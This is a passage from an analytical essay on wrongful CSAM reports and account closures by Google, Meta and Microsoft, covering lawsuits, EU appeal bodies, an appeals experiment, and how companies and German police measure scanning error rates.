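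A message asking the parent about the photo would often clear up whether it shows abuse. It would also alert a real abuser, who could then destroy the evidence, so companies report first.

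## Preserving the evidence and closing the account

A company that reports a user for CSAM normally closes the user's account as well, so the user can lose years of family photos. American law requires it to preserve the contents of the report for a year. The company keeps that copy for investigators, and the law gives the user no right to see it.

### What the user loses

The damage from a closed account depends on how much a person relies on one company. Google's *Your account is disabled* explains that the owner of a disabled account can't use any Google service that requires signing in. The owner also can't use "Sign in with Google" to log in to accounts at other companies. Google lets some people download their data after a closure, but may refuse if it closed the account over child sexual abuse. If an appeal fails, Google will consider deleting the account.

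Losing an account can also lock a customer out of accounts at companies that never flagged anything. Banks, shops and social networks often send a security code to a customer's phone or email address before letting them in, and a customer who has lost both can't receive the code.

### Why companies close accounts

The reporting statute does not require a company to close anyone's account. Knowingly possessing CSAM is a federal crime, which gives a company a strong reason to cut off access to an illegal file, but it could do that by removing the file alone. Closing the account also guards against future violations, since someone who has uploaded one abuse image may well upload another, and each one the company learns of creates a new duty to report and a new risk of a fine. A company that reported a user but left the account open would also struggle to justify that decision to a victim's lawyer.

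Companies write their contracts to allow this, and their rules prohibit more than criminal law does. Google forbids portraying children "in a manner that could result in" their sexual exploitation, a phrase that could cover many pictures no prosecutor would prosecute anyone over.

Companies also have a financial reason to close accounts. Suppose losing a customer costs a company $100, and keeping an abuser costs it an average of $10,000 in reviews, lawsuits and bad press. To minimize its expected costs, the company should close any account with more than about a 1% chance of belonging to an abuser. These amounts are invented, but one user among billions is probably worth much less than $100 to a free service.

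### The fathers in San Francisco and Houston

The best-documented wrongful closures come from a New York Times investigation by Kashmir Hill. *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (Hill, 2022) describes two fathers whom Google reported within days of each other. Both asked Hill to use only their first names.

Mark, a stay-at-home father in San Francisco, noticed on a Friday night in February 2021 that his son's penis was swollen and sore. A nurse asked for photos before a video appointment the next morning. Mark took them with his Android phone, and his wife texted some to her iPhone to send to the clinic. The doctor used the photos to diagnose the problem and prescribed antibiotics, which cleared it up.

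Mark's phone had also backed up the photos to Google, where a classifier the company had developed in 2018 flagged them. Under Google's usual procedure, an employee would then have looked at the photos and confirmed the flag. Two days after taking the photos, Mark got a notice that Google had disabled his account for "harmful content" that might be illegal.

He had once worked on a large technology company's automated system for taking down videos, and he assumed that a person would soon sort the matter out. He filled in a form explaining the infection. A few days later Google refused to restore the account and gave no reason. He had lost his email, contacts and the photos of his son's first years. He had also lost his phone number, because his phone plan was with Google.

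Within a week of the photos, the San Francisco police had obtained search warrants for Mark's internet searches, location history, messages and stored files. The investigator, Nicholas Hillard, concluded that "no crime occurred". He tried to contact Mark, but the phone number and email address no longer worked, presumably because Google had shut them off. Mark did not learn that he had been a suspect until December 2021, ten months later, when the police sent him a letter.

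Mark asked Hillard to tell Google that he was innocent, but Hillard replied that there was nothing he could do. Mark appealed again, enclosing the police report, and Google refused again. In the summer of 2022, Google told him that it was permanently deleting the account. He asked a lawyer about suing and decided that it was "probably not worth $7,000".

Cassio's trouble in Houston began a day after Mark's. His toddler also had a genital infection, and a pediatrician had asked for photos. His phone backed them up to Google Photos, and he sent them to his wife through Google's chat service. Google disabled his account while he was buying a house. When he asked his mortgage broker to use a new email address, the broker became suspicious, and Cassio's estate agent had to vouch for him.

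A Houston detective called Cassio in that fall. He showed the detective his messages with the pediatrician, and the police quickly cleared him. Google still refused to return his paid account, which was ten years old. A customer support representative told him that sending the pictures to his wife had broken the chat service's rules against exploiting children.

Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, gave Hill two reasons for the decision about Mark. Reviewers had seen no rash or redness in his photos. They had also searched the rest of his account and found a video from six months earlier that showed a naked woman in bed with a small child. Mark couldn't recall filming it but thought it might show his wife and son one morning.

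Neither reason is strong. A doctor had looked at the photos and found something to treat. The video is weak confirmation because reviewers found it by searching the family's whole archive, a practice the EFF criticized. If a reviewer would find one in 10,000 innocent family pictures questionable, an archive of 20,000 would have about an 86% chance of containing at least one. Companies have good reason to search this way, because it can uncover more victims when the first flag is right. But finding one more doubtful item in a large archive should barely increase a company's confidence in the first flag.

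Google's reviewers and the police also applied different standards. Hillard had to decide whether Mark had committed a crime, while Google had to decide whether he had broken its rules, and it could do so regardless of what the police said. A Google spokeswoman told Hill that the company stood by its decisions.

Fallon McNulty, who managed the CyberTipline, praised Google's ability to find new images for police to investigate as "an example of the system working as it should". The police corrected the mistake in both cases, so the part of the system that leads to an arrest arguably worked. But the law did not require anyone to tell Google about the correction. The CyberTipline's published statistics were not corrected either, and include both boys among the more than 4,260 "potential new child victims" of 2021.

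According to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*, Hill has since said that neither father ever recovered his account. One of them did get back some of the data that Google had given to the police.

Two mothers did get their accounts back, but only after the Times contacted Google. Hill described the first case in a December 2022 follow-up, which Tsai (2023) excerpts in *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images*. A Colorado woman's nine-year-old had used her old phone to upload a YouTube video of himself dancing naked. It took her weeks to find out why Google had closed her account and four months to get it back. In 2023 Google restored Jennifer Watkins's account a day after a Times reporter asked about it, following more than a month of failed attempts on her own, according to the NZ Herald. Google said it understood that the content in her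 case "was not uploaded maliciously", which was also true of the two fathers who were following medical advice.

Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over CSAM in 2021, and even more in the first half of 2022. Nobody outside the company knows how many belonged to people like Mark. Jon Callas, then a technologist at the EFF, guessed that there could be "tens, hundreds, thousands more", and suspected that most people wrongly accused of this would never say so publicly.

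### The Meta closures

From 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta, which owns both, had closed their accounts and falsely accused them of child sexual exploitation. CTV News reported that Yassmine Boussihmed, a 26-year-old in the Netherlands, lost her dress shop's account, which had more than 5,000 followers, in April 2025. In Atlanta, Meta permanently disabled the accounts of Tara Hanover and her teenage daughter, according to WSB-TV's *2 moms say Meta wrongly shut down their Facebook, Instagram*.

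More than 100 people told the BBC that summer that Meta had wrongly banned them, and the number later passed 500. Meta gave three of them their accounts back shortly after journalists raised their cases. A petition about the bans had 36,000 signatures by August 2025, according to The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans*.

Meta said little about individual cases. TechRound reported that in June 2025 the company admitted wrongly removing some Facebook Groups but denied any wider problem. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reported that in July Meta announced "aggressive action" against rule-breaking accounts, including removing 635,000 for sexualized comments and imagery involving children.

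Meta also tightened its rules that month. Schneider (2025) notes in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* that Meta could now disable an account because its owner had liked or saved infringing content, where the earlier rules had mentioned only a loss of some features. The stricter rules may have caused some of the later closures, but they can't explain Boussihmed's in April. Under these rules, Meta probably closed many accounts without telling NCMEC, since liking a picture is often not an apparent violation of federal law. Several users told the BBC that they feared the police. Some of them probably had no report against them, but users can't easily tell that from a closure notice naming child exploitation.

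Drawing on a New York Times report, Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta announced in March 2026 that it would let AI judge more of the accounts accused of breaking its rules. Meta had deleted an account belonging to Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, over alleged child exploitation. Hackers had taken over her accounts. She sent identity documents, complained to the FTC and wrote to Meta's employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only when the Times intervened.

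If the hackers posted real abuse material, Rodney's case resembles the German hijackings. Such attacks aren't rare. In May 2026 hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said that its new AI tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations. He added that Meta's older tools had closed all five accounts the Times asked about. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames the newest AI for those five cases, but it doesn't show how many mistakes Meta makes. The 13% doesn't show this either, because Meta has not published the figure for human staff. If the 13% refers to mistakes per decision, the total would still rise if the company made more than about 15% more decisions.

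The complaints don't reveal the error rate either. The Wire (2026) reports Meta's statement that it had removed 36 million pieces of child exploitation content and 4 million accounts in a year. The petition's 60,000 signatures equal 1.5% of those accounts, but that percentage isn't an error rate, because people sign petitions for others, some users lost their accounts under different rules (one business the Times described was accused of fraud), and some who complain are guilty. Many who were wrongly accused will also have kept quiet, as Callas suspected. If 1% of the 4 million closures were mistakes, 40,000 accounts would have been closed wrongly.

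The restored accounts are evidence that mistakes happened and that a second review was often enough to find them. They are weak evidence of how common mistakes were, because reporters tend to pick the cases that look most like errors. Meta may also have restored a few accounts just to avoid bad press.

### What a wrongly reported user can sue over

A user may want to sue over the report or the account closure. The reporting immunity blocks most claims about the report. Part of William Lawshe's suit against Verizon survived the immunity for a time, but the case settled and the order was vacated, so later plaintiffs have no ruling to rely on. Pfefferkorn adds that the plaintiffs in the two earlier suits over reports, both of which failed, had criminal convictions. Courts have therefore hardly ever had to apply the immunity to an innocent person.

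Section 230 gives companies two separate protections against claims about the closure. One prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of what its users post, and judges have read it to cover decisions to remove posts and users. The other protects a service that restricts access to objectionable material "in good faith". The first is more useful to a company because it doesn't depend on good faith, so it covers careless closures too.

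Microsoft used the second in *Deutsch v. Microsoft*, the case closest to the fathers' situation. PhotoDNA flagged a file in a man's OneDrive, a person at Microsoft allegedly confirmed it, and the company permanently blocked him and reported him to NCMEC. He took Microsoft to arbitration for breach of contract, negligence, invasion of privacy and consumer fraud, and lost. He challenged the result in federal court, which upheld it in April 2023.

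The account holder had argued that Microsoft should have to produce the picture. The arbitrator and the court both disagreed, because handing over real CSAM would be a crime. The court said that "whether Microsoft made a mistake is irrelevant" as long as it acted in good faith, and found good faith because Microsoft had neither singled him out nor tried to harm a competitor. A company that honestly relied on a very inaccurate scanner would pass that test.

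Goldman, in *Microsoft Can Terminate User Account for Allegedly Possessing CSAM*, wondered whether the file was CSAM. The account holder told him that the police had never been in touch, and few guilty people would draw public attention to such a file. Both points suggest that the file may not have been CSAM, but police also fail to follow up many accurate reports. A court can decide a lawsuit about good faith without determining whether the file was CSAM.

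The outcome was the same in *Baker v. Google* (2024), which a user brought without a lawyer after Google closed her account over alleged CSAM. Goldman reports in *Google Can Terminate Account Based on CSAM Allegations* that the court found nothing in her contract that prevented the closure. His *Another Facebook Account Termination, Another Failed Lawsuit* and *Section 230's Application to Account Terminations, CSAM, and More* (2026) cover two later cases about other kinds of closure, which show most of the remaining obstacles to these lawsuits.

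| What the user claims | What defeated the claim | Decided case |
|---|---|---|
| The company broke its contract | The terms let the company close accounts | *Thompson v. The Meet Group* (2026) |
| The company broke its contract | Section 230 | *Karam v. Meta* (2025) |
| The company took the user's property | The user doesn't own the account | *Thompson* |
| The company violated the Constitution | The company is private | *Baker*, *Karam* |
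| The company broke consumer protection law | Section 230 | *Deutsch* (2023) |
| The user lost income or suffered distress | The terms exclude such damages | *Karam* |

In *Thompson*, the court would not apply the good-faith protection without first learning why the service had closed the account, but the user lost on the other grounds. In late October 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a Canadian news site's contract claim over its canceled Facebook account, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where Google and Meta are based.

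A wrongly accused user may lose in court even if the platform admits its mistake. Halle St. John, a children's entertainer in Cleveland, sued Meta after it accused her of child sexual exploitation and took down her accounts. Meta conceded the error and restored them, but a magistrate ruled against her, News 5 Cleveland reported.

Goldman thinks companies should have this freedom even though they will inevitably make mistakes. A service that had to defend every closure in court would face lawsuits from users it removed as well as from victims of those it kept. It would probably keep more abusers, and a child has more at stake than someone who loses an email account. That is a good argument against damages for every honest mistake, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to look again when the police have cleared someone, which would have been easy for Google in two cases. The law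 professor Kate Klonick told Hill that companies need a "robust process" for reinstating innocent people.

Returning the user's data would be a smaller remedy. Jason Scott, a digital archivist, told the Times that the law should require companies to return users' data even after closing an account for a violation. A company could not lawfully return an illegal picture, and might not know what else an account contains. But Google had already searched Mark's account, so it could have withheld the disputed photos and the video and returned everything else.

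Two developments in one case suggest that courts might do more. A federal judge in San Francisco rejected Meta's argument that its terms of service rule out claims by people who lost hacked accounts, according to MLex's *Claims Meta illegally failed to help hacked Facebook users given weight* (2026). The judge told the users to make their claims more specific, and indicated in July that the revised suit would probably proceed, as Yuan (2026) reports in *Claims against Meta over account hacking likely to go forward*. The users complain that Meta failed to help them, not that it misjudged their posts. Someone like Rodney, whom Meta accused because of what hackers did, might be able to make the same argument.

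A user sued Microsoft in Rotterdam over a blocked OneDrive account. Microsoft said American law prevented it from showing the picture to the court, much as in *Deutsch*. The Dutch judge held that Microsoft had therefore failed to justify the closure and ordered it to lift the block, according to Techzine's *Judge forces Microsoft to lift OneDrive ban*. Microsoft won a similar Dutch case in 2020, in which it was able to substantiate its decision.

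## Hearing an appeal

Microsoft said in Rotterdam that it could not show a picture, and the same difficulty affects ordinary appeals, which users make to the company itself.

### What a fair appeal needs

To contest an accusation, a person needs notice of it, the reasons for it and a chance to see the evidence. A fair procedure also needs a reviewer who did not make the original decision, and a remedy that undoes the damage if the appeal succeeds. The law on CSAM makes all five harder to provide, usually to protect children or an investigation.

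The American reporting statute does not require a company to tell users that it has reported them. Users normally learn that they have lost an account, and may hear about the report only when the police contact them. The draft EU law would require companies to notify users, but only once the police had cleared the notice.

The statute does not stop a company from giving reasons, but a precise explanation would tell an abuser which picture the company had found and perhaps how to avoid detection next time. Companies therefore have a reason to send everyone the same vague message. An innocent user who gets that message may not know which photo to explain.

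Evidence is the hardest problem in an appeal. As *Deutsch v. Microsoft* showed, a user can't insist on seeing the picture, even to dispute that it is CSAM. Users who still have a copy can't safely attach it to the appeal, since the company might report it again.

The company can ask a different employee to review the file, but that employee follows the same instructions as the first. NCMEC and the police can also lawfully view the file, but neither hears appeals about closed accounts. A company may also ignore what the police conclude, as Google did in San Francisco.

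A company can easily reopen an account, but withdrawing a report is harder, and the statute has no procedure for it. NCMEC must make each report available to the police, who may act on it within days. Amazon retracted more than a million reports in 2026, but these concerned pictures from the public web rather than customers' files. Even if an appeal succeeds, the company must keep the contents of the report until the one-year preservation period ends.

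### Three ways to contest a removal

Congress added an appeal process to copyright law in 1998. When a copyright owner complains about a post, the service removes it and tells the uploader. The uploader can send a counter-notice, declaring under penalty of perjury that they believe in good faith the removal was a mistake, and accepting the jurisdiction of a federal court. The service forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and puts the post back after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant sues first.

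The service doesn't have to decide who is right. It can restore the post without losing its protection against the copyright owner, but it is protected against the uploader only if it follows the procedure. Copyright law therefore gives a service immunity for a mistaken removal only if it offers an appeal. Section 2258B and the TAKE IT DOWN Act don't set this condition.

Congress had good reason to leave copyright law's counter-notice out of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because few people could afford to sue within two weeks to keep an intimate picture of themselves offline. But it could have required a review of the uploader's objection while the picture stayed down. As the law stands, if a stalker falsely claims to act for an adult performer and gets pictures she posted of herself removed, she depends on the platform's goodwill to get them back.

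The copyright procedure would not work for CSAM either, because usually no private complainant is waiting to sue, and a company that restored a picture by default might be committing a crime.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, gives users three things:

1. **A statement of reasons.** The service must explain what it did, which law or rule it relied on, and whether software detected the content or made the decision.
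2. **An internal complaint.** The user has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, and the platform may not leave the decision to software alone.
3. **An outside dispute body.** An independent body with a regulator's certificate reviews the decision. Its ruling does not bind the platform, but the platform must take part in good faith.

*The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a paper about online advertising, explains that the last two are open to people who report content as well as people who post it. They can therefore correct both kinds of error.

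These two rights apply only to online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public. They do not cover email or private cloud storage, so a European parent in the position of the fathers in San Francisco and Houston would get a statement of reasons but no outside review. The temporary exemption from the ePrivacy rules requires companies that scan private messages to accept complaints.

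Internal complaint processes also vary in quality. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that their appeals did not appear to let users give explanations or supporting evidence. A parent's whole defense may be a message from a doctor, so an appeal that can't include one is close to useless. The Commission also objected to Meta's tools for reporting illegal content, and Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (3 December 2026) covers Meta's obligations on such reporting.

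### A laboratory test of the outside appeal

*Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) starts from the findings that services remove too much material over copyright and that uploaders rarely object. In a 2004 test, seven of ten Dutch providers removed or blocked an 1871 text, long out of copyright, because a fictitious owner had complained. Uploaders often contest less than 1% of removals, although studies found that 28% to 37% of complaints to Google's search services were legally questionable.

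Fiala and Husovec recreated this situation with 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Half played providers and half played content creators, but the instructions didn't mention online content. Each round went as follows:

1. The provider had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. "Yes" counted as taking content down and "no" as keeping it up. Half the mazes had a solution.
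2. A takedown cost the creator 4 of the 10 tokens that each player started with. The provider paid nothing for a wrong takedown, but each item wrongly kept up added ten percentage points to the risk of losing everything earned in that set of five rounds.
3. The creator, who had 30 seconds to study the maze, could pay 2 tokens to object. A quarter of objections took effect, which cost the provider 1 token and gave it a chance to reconsider.

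These payoffs are lopsided in the same way as those of the American reporting law. When there was no outside body, the players adapted to them. Between the first 15 rounds and the last 15, wrong decisions rose from 28% to 42%, and the share of those mistakes that were wrong takedowns rose from 59% to 72%, as providers learned that a takedown was safe. Creators learned that objecting was a waste of tokens, and the share of takedowns they contested fell from 20% to 12%.

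In a second version, a creator whose objection had failed could pay 5 tokens to appeal to an outside body. If the body agreed with the creator, it reversed the decision and the creator received 8 tokens from the provider. The table compares the last 15 rounds of each version.

| | No outside body | Outside body |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong takedowns, as a share of first decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Content wrongly kept up, as a share of first decisions | 12% | 18% |
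| Takedowns that creators contested | 12% | 44% |
| Cases with the right final outcome | 58% | 75% |

The providers' first decisions were wrong 37% of the time instead of 42%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from the appeals body. Creators appealed in 90 of 97 possible cases and won 58. The prospect of an appeal made providers more accurate on easy mazes, where correct first decisions rose from 61% to 74%, but not on hard ones. By analogy, the threat of an appeal might make a company more careful with a holiday snapshot, but it wouldn't help a reviewer judge a picture whose meaning depends on context outside the image.

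The experiment is good evidence that people complain more when complaining works. It is weaker evidence that an outside body makes better decisions, because the outside body in the experiment was a computer program that always knew the right answer. Nobody in the game represented people hurt by harmful content. The rise in content wrongly kept up, from 12% to 18%, fell just short of statistical significance. In a maze game, such a rise means a few lost tokens, but in CSAM detection it would mean missing 50% more real cases.

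### What happened when Europe tried it

Eleven dispute bodies are now certified under the DSA. According to Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, all of them are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. That removes the feature Fiala and Husovec were testing, a fee the provider pays only when it is wrong. Sullivan et al. argue that fees meant to improve quality now encourage quantity instead.

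Appeals Centre Europe, a nonprofit with reviewers in Dublin, publishes the most useful figures. It asks the platform for the disputed content and checks the decision against the platform's own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user by default. The next table draws on two of the Centre's *Transparency Reports*, which cover the overlapping periods November 2024 to August 2025 and April 2025 to March 2026.

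| | To August 2025 | To March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings | 1,565 | 10,285 |
| For the user by default | 52% | 72% |
| For the user after review | 25% | 17% |
| For the platform after review | 23% | 12% |
| Users' success rate, counting defaults | 77% | 88% |
| Users' success rate where the Centre saw the content | 52% | 59% |

About two thirds of the wins in the widely reported 77% success rate were default rulings, which show only that the platform did not supply the content. As platforms ignored a larger share of requests, the success rate rose by 11 points overall and by 7 points among reviewed cases.

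The gap is widest for closed accounts. In the first period, users won more than 90% of these disputes, mostly by default. By March 2026 the Centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts. It had seen the relevant content in fewer than 150 of them, and it sided with the user in 35% of those. Even these cases may be unrepresentative, since platforms could be more willing to find the content when they expect to win.

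The platforms often said they could not find the content, even though users had supplied the details the platforms had agreed were enough. Sometimes they sent only the text of the user's profile. In some cases they argued that the dispute system did not cover suspensions for repeated violations, a position the Centre disputes.

YouTube supplied nothing in the first period. In Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals* (2025), it said the Centre had not put in place "the privacy safeguards necessary" for sharing user data, and that it would not share any without an agreement that complied with EU data protection law. It also pointed out that creators could still use YouTube's own appeals. The privacy objection was reasonable, since the disputed material can be personal. YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and the first content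 had arrived by March 2026. But Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports that Google, which owns YouTube, supplied two of the more than 850 items the Centre requested in the year to September 2026, so the missing agreement was evidently not the only obstacle.

The platforms have little reason to cooperate. A platform pays a fee even if it sends the file and wins the dispute. If it ignores the request, it loses by default, but the ruling isn't binding. By August 2025, Meta had carried out about half of the adverse rulings it had responded to. Platforms can also save money if fewer users know the bodies exist, and the Centre complains that most platforms explain this option badly.

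In the year to September 2026, the Centre received 43,000 disputes and sided with users in 74% of the cases where it saw the content. This figure doesn't measure how often platforms wrongly remove posts, because people bring the disputes they expect to win, and many disputes concern content that a platform left up. From April to September, scams were the most common subject of eligible disputes, and the Centre had earlier overturned 80% of decisions to leave suspected scams online. For removed posts alone, the rate at which the Centre sided with users was 52% in the year to March 2026. For posts removed as adult nudity or sexual activity, it was 48% (111 of 229).

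The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* examines the system's problems and possible solutions. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), a newer body that opened on 8 September, may be closer to the rule that Fiala and Husovec tested, as it says that platforms will pay the costs of decisions against them.

None of this helps a person accused over CSAM much. Appeals Centre Europe does not take disputes about CSAM or hacked accounts, so someone whose account was hijacked to post abuse material is excluded on both grounds. Impress accepts disputes over accounts that a platform suspended for illegal content, which could in principle include CSAM. But the platform could hardly send it the image, the same obstacle that the courts face.

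### How often CSAM appeals succeed

People accused over CSAM must therefore rely mainly on the company's own appeals process. The European Commission has collected figures from the companies that scan under the temporary exemption. The third column of the table divides complaints by the number of accounts or items each company acted on. These ratios are approximate because the companies count different things.

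| Company and year | Complaints | Complaints per 100 actions | Accounts or items restored | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | 297 | 47 | 10 accounts | 3.4% |
| Google, 2024 | 216 | 43 | 19 accounts | 8.8% |
| Meta, 2023 | about 254,500 | 7 | about 11,600 items | 4.6% |
| Meta, 2024 | about 76,900 | 5 | about 1,800 items | 2.3% |
| Yubo, 2023 | 1,159 | 15 | about 50 accounts | 4.3% |
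| Yubo, 2024 | 31 | 0.7 | none | 0% |

LinkedIn received one complaint in the two years and Microsoft none. No company reported any complaints filed in court. That is unsurprising, since a lawsuit costs money and makes the accusation public.

Google's users were much more likely to complain than Meta's, probably because people who lose a Google account can also lose their email and photos. Google's reviewers had confirmed every item in these figures as CSAM before users complained, but Google still restored 19 accounts in 2024, nearly 4% of the 503 it had reported. The second reviewer may have disagreed with the first, or the picture may have been illegal but the user blameless, for example because someone had hijacked the account.

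Complaints to Yubo fell from 1,159 to 31 in a year, while the number of cases it identified fell by less than half. Such a large drop in complaints seems more likely to come from a change in how Yubo counted them, or in how easily users could make them, than from better software.

Success rates of 2% to 9% don't necessarily mean that a company made few mistakes, because they also depend on who appeals and how well the company handles the appeal. Fiala and Husovec suggest that people may not appeal because the content isn't worth the trouble, they assume that the company knows the law better, the appeal looks hopeless, or they fear retaliation. People accused of child abuse have further reasons not to appeal, since the accusation is shameful and a sensible lawyer might advise against writing to a company that could pass the explanation to the police.

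Guilty users also appeal, since they lose almost nothing by trying, and their failed appeals lower the success rate. The table below shows how two companies with very different records could publish almost the same figures. The numbers are invented, and at both companies 5% of correctly accused users appeal.

| | Few mistakes | Many mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Mistaken removals | 300 | 5,000 |
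| Wrongly accused users who appeal | 150 (50%) | 500 (10%) |
| Correctly accused users who appeal | 4,985 | 4,750 |
| Successful appeals | 120 | 125 |
| Success rate | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Mistakes left uncorrected | 180 | 4,875 |

Both companies would report that users appealed slightly over 5% of removals and won about 2.3% of those appeals, close to Meta's reported figures for 2024. The second company makes nearly 17 times as many mistakes, but its users are more discouraged from appealing and its reviewers are less willing to reverse a decision. An outsider could tell the two apart only by checking a sample of the removals that nobody appealed.

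## Measuring the error rate of a running system

Under the EU's temporary exemption, companies must publish error rates for their scanning and counts of appeals. The European Commission collected these rates, and most of those for 2024 look low. But the companies calculated them from different quantities, so they can't be ranked by these rates.

| Company | Error rate, 2024 | What the company divided | Mistakes the rate can include |
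|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches its reviewers rejected, by all hash matches | Those a reviewer noticed |
| Meta | 0.12% (about 1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored, by items acted on | Those a user appealed and won |
| Yubo | 13% | Grooming flags on which moderators took no action, by all such flags | Those a moderator noticed |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | Account actions reversed, by appeals | Those a user appealed and won |
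| Microsoft | None | | |

### What each company counted

Google's ten errors are matches that its reviewers rejected, so the owners presumably lost some privacy and little else. The rate leaves out mistakes the reviewers missed, which are the ones that close innocent people's accounts. After appeals, Google restored nearly 4% of the accounts it had reported that year. Counting those restorations as errors, which is close to Meta's method, gives an error rate about seven times higher than Google's own method does.

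Google's rate also covers only hash matching. The company uses a classifier to find new images, and that is how it flagged the San Francisco father's photos. The Commission's table has no error rate for the classifier.

Meta's rate is the product of two other numbers:

error rate = (share of actions that users appeal) × (share of appeals that they win)

In 2024, 0.12% of items were successfully appealed (5.1% × 2.3%), down from 0.32% in 2023 (7.1% × 4.6%). Better software or a more tedious appeal form could explain the drop. If only one in ten of Meta's mistakes led to a successful appeal, the actual error rate for 2024 would be 1.2%, or about 18,000 items.

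Yubo's 13% is the only rate in the table that clearly covers software judging new content. If the 4,484 cases Yubo identified in 2024 were the other 87%, moderators opened about 670 more without finding a case. It is unclear exactly what the rate measures, because the table defines it in terms of grooming while a comment beside it adds new CSAM. A moderator may also take no action on a conversation because it contains no proof, even though the software had good reason to flag it.

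LinkedIn calculated its 0% error rate by dividing zero by zero, which is undefined. It had found one abuse image among more than 24 million images and videos. Microsoft left the rate blank, saying it had too little data to calculate one. This was more candid than using Meta's method, which would have given about 0.06%, based on the 34 items for which Microsoft reversed its decision out of the roughly 58,000 it identified in 2023 and 2024.

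The Commission adopted a standard reporting form in November 2024, but none of the five companies used it for that year, arguing that it had arrived too late. The companies are supposed to publish the reports behind the table. When the journalist Meister requested access to all ten reports (*Provider "reports on the processing of personal data"*, 2025), the Commission took more than 45 working days to answer.

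A company can also lower its reported error rate by checking less. Google's method counts the matches that reviewers reject, so a company without reviewers would report no errors. Amazon could have published an error rate of zero for its million reports before its reviewers opened the files and found that 99.6% of the flags were wrong. A duty to publish error rates may reward the company that checks least unless the law also says how to look for errors.

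### What the German police find

Police see the reports that companies send, so they can notice mistakes that the companies missed. The figures that critics of scanning cite most come from Germany. According to a joint press release from the German interior ministry, federal criminal police and commissioner against child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025), Germany received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024. Of these, 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law and 48% were not. For 2023, a German parliamentary paper (Bundestag, 2025) gives 89,336 relevant reports, just under half of that year's total.

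The share had barely changed by June 2026. Meister (2026) reports in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that the police were then receiving more than 500 reports a day, about half of them not criminally relevant.

Meister and Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, both call the irrelevant half false reports. Vogtschmidt sees them as an intrusion into private lives, particularly those of minors. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer gives an "actual error rate" of 50% to 75%, which he attributes to the German police and a former EU commissioner. Both this range and Google's 0.54% could be right, because they measure different things. If the range were the software's error rate, Google's figure would be implausible.

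German police check whether a report describes a crime under German law, while American companies report what appears to violate American law. The two laws differ most over teenagers. American companies must report attempts to entice anyone under 18 into illegal sexual activity. In Germany, grooming someone aged 14 to 17 is not currently a crime, as Kerstin Claus, the commissioner against child sexual abuse, complains in DW's *Germany records rise in sexual violence against children* (2026). NCMEC's grooming reports about the EU rose from 32,303 in 2023 to 106,069 in 2024. A company that reports an adult's approach to a 15-year-old in Berlin may be following American law and still add to the half of reports that German police find irrelevant.

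Four invented reports show how the categories come apart.

| What the company reports | Is it CSAM? | Is it a crime in Germany? | Can the police act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known abuse image, with no trace of the sender | Yes | Yes | No |
| An adult's sexual messages to a 15-year-old | No | Possibly not | Only if it is a crime |
| A parent's photo of a rash, taken for a doctor | No | No | No |
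| An abuse image posted from a hijacked account | Yes | Yes, by the hijacker | Only if they find the hijacker |

The software made an error only on the parent's photo, although the owner of the hijacked account is just as innocent. A critic who counts every report that produces no result as a false positive includes the first image, which shows a real child being abused, while a defender who counts only image recognition errors leaves out the hijacked account.

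The critics' 48% figure still matters because it roughly measures how often Germans' lawful messages end up with the federal police. That is an intrusion, whichever country's law the company was following. The figure is a poor guide to the quality of the scanners, and nobody has published a breakdown of the 99,375 irrelevant reports that would show how many were the scanners' fault.

### From relevant reports to cases

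The BKA checks whether a report is criminally relevant, works out which local police force is responsible and passes the case on. Its president, Holger Münch, said it forwarded about 16,000 cases in 2024, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. That is 8% of the reports NCMEC sent, but the other 92% were not necessarily worthless.

Cases and reports are different units, however. The Commission notes that in Sweden one police report can cover several company reports about the same user. Police also lose some genuine cases because they can't find the sender, which is unrelated to the scanner's accuracy. Münch said that police can identify a suspect from 75% of leads, and expected this to rise to 95% if internet providers had to keep records for three months of who used which IP address.

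National figures differ so much that they are nearly impossible to compare. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases, about one for every five reports. Belgium's count of reports fell from 11,910 to 4,284 in a year, at least partly because it began to count only those suitable for investigation. Latvia listed 30 reports where NCMEC counted 6,618, because Latvia leaves out any report that did not lead to criminal proceedings. A critic who compared the two Latvian figures could wrongly conclude that 99.5% of the reports were false.

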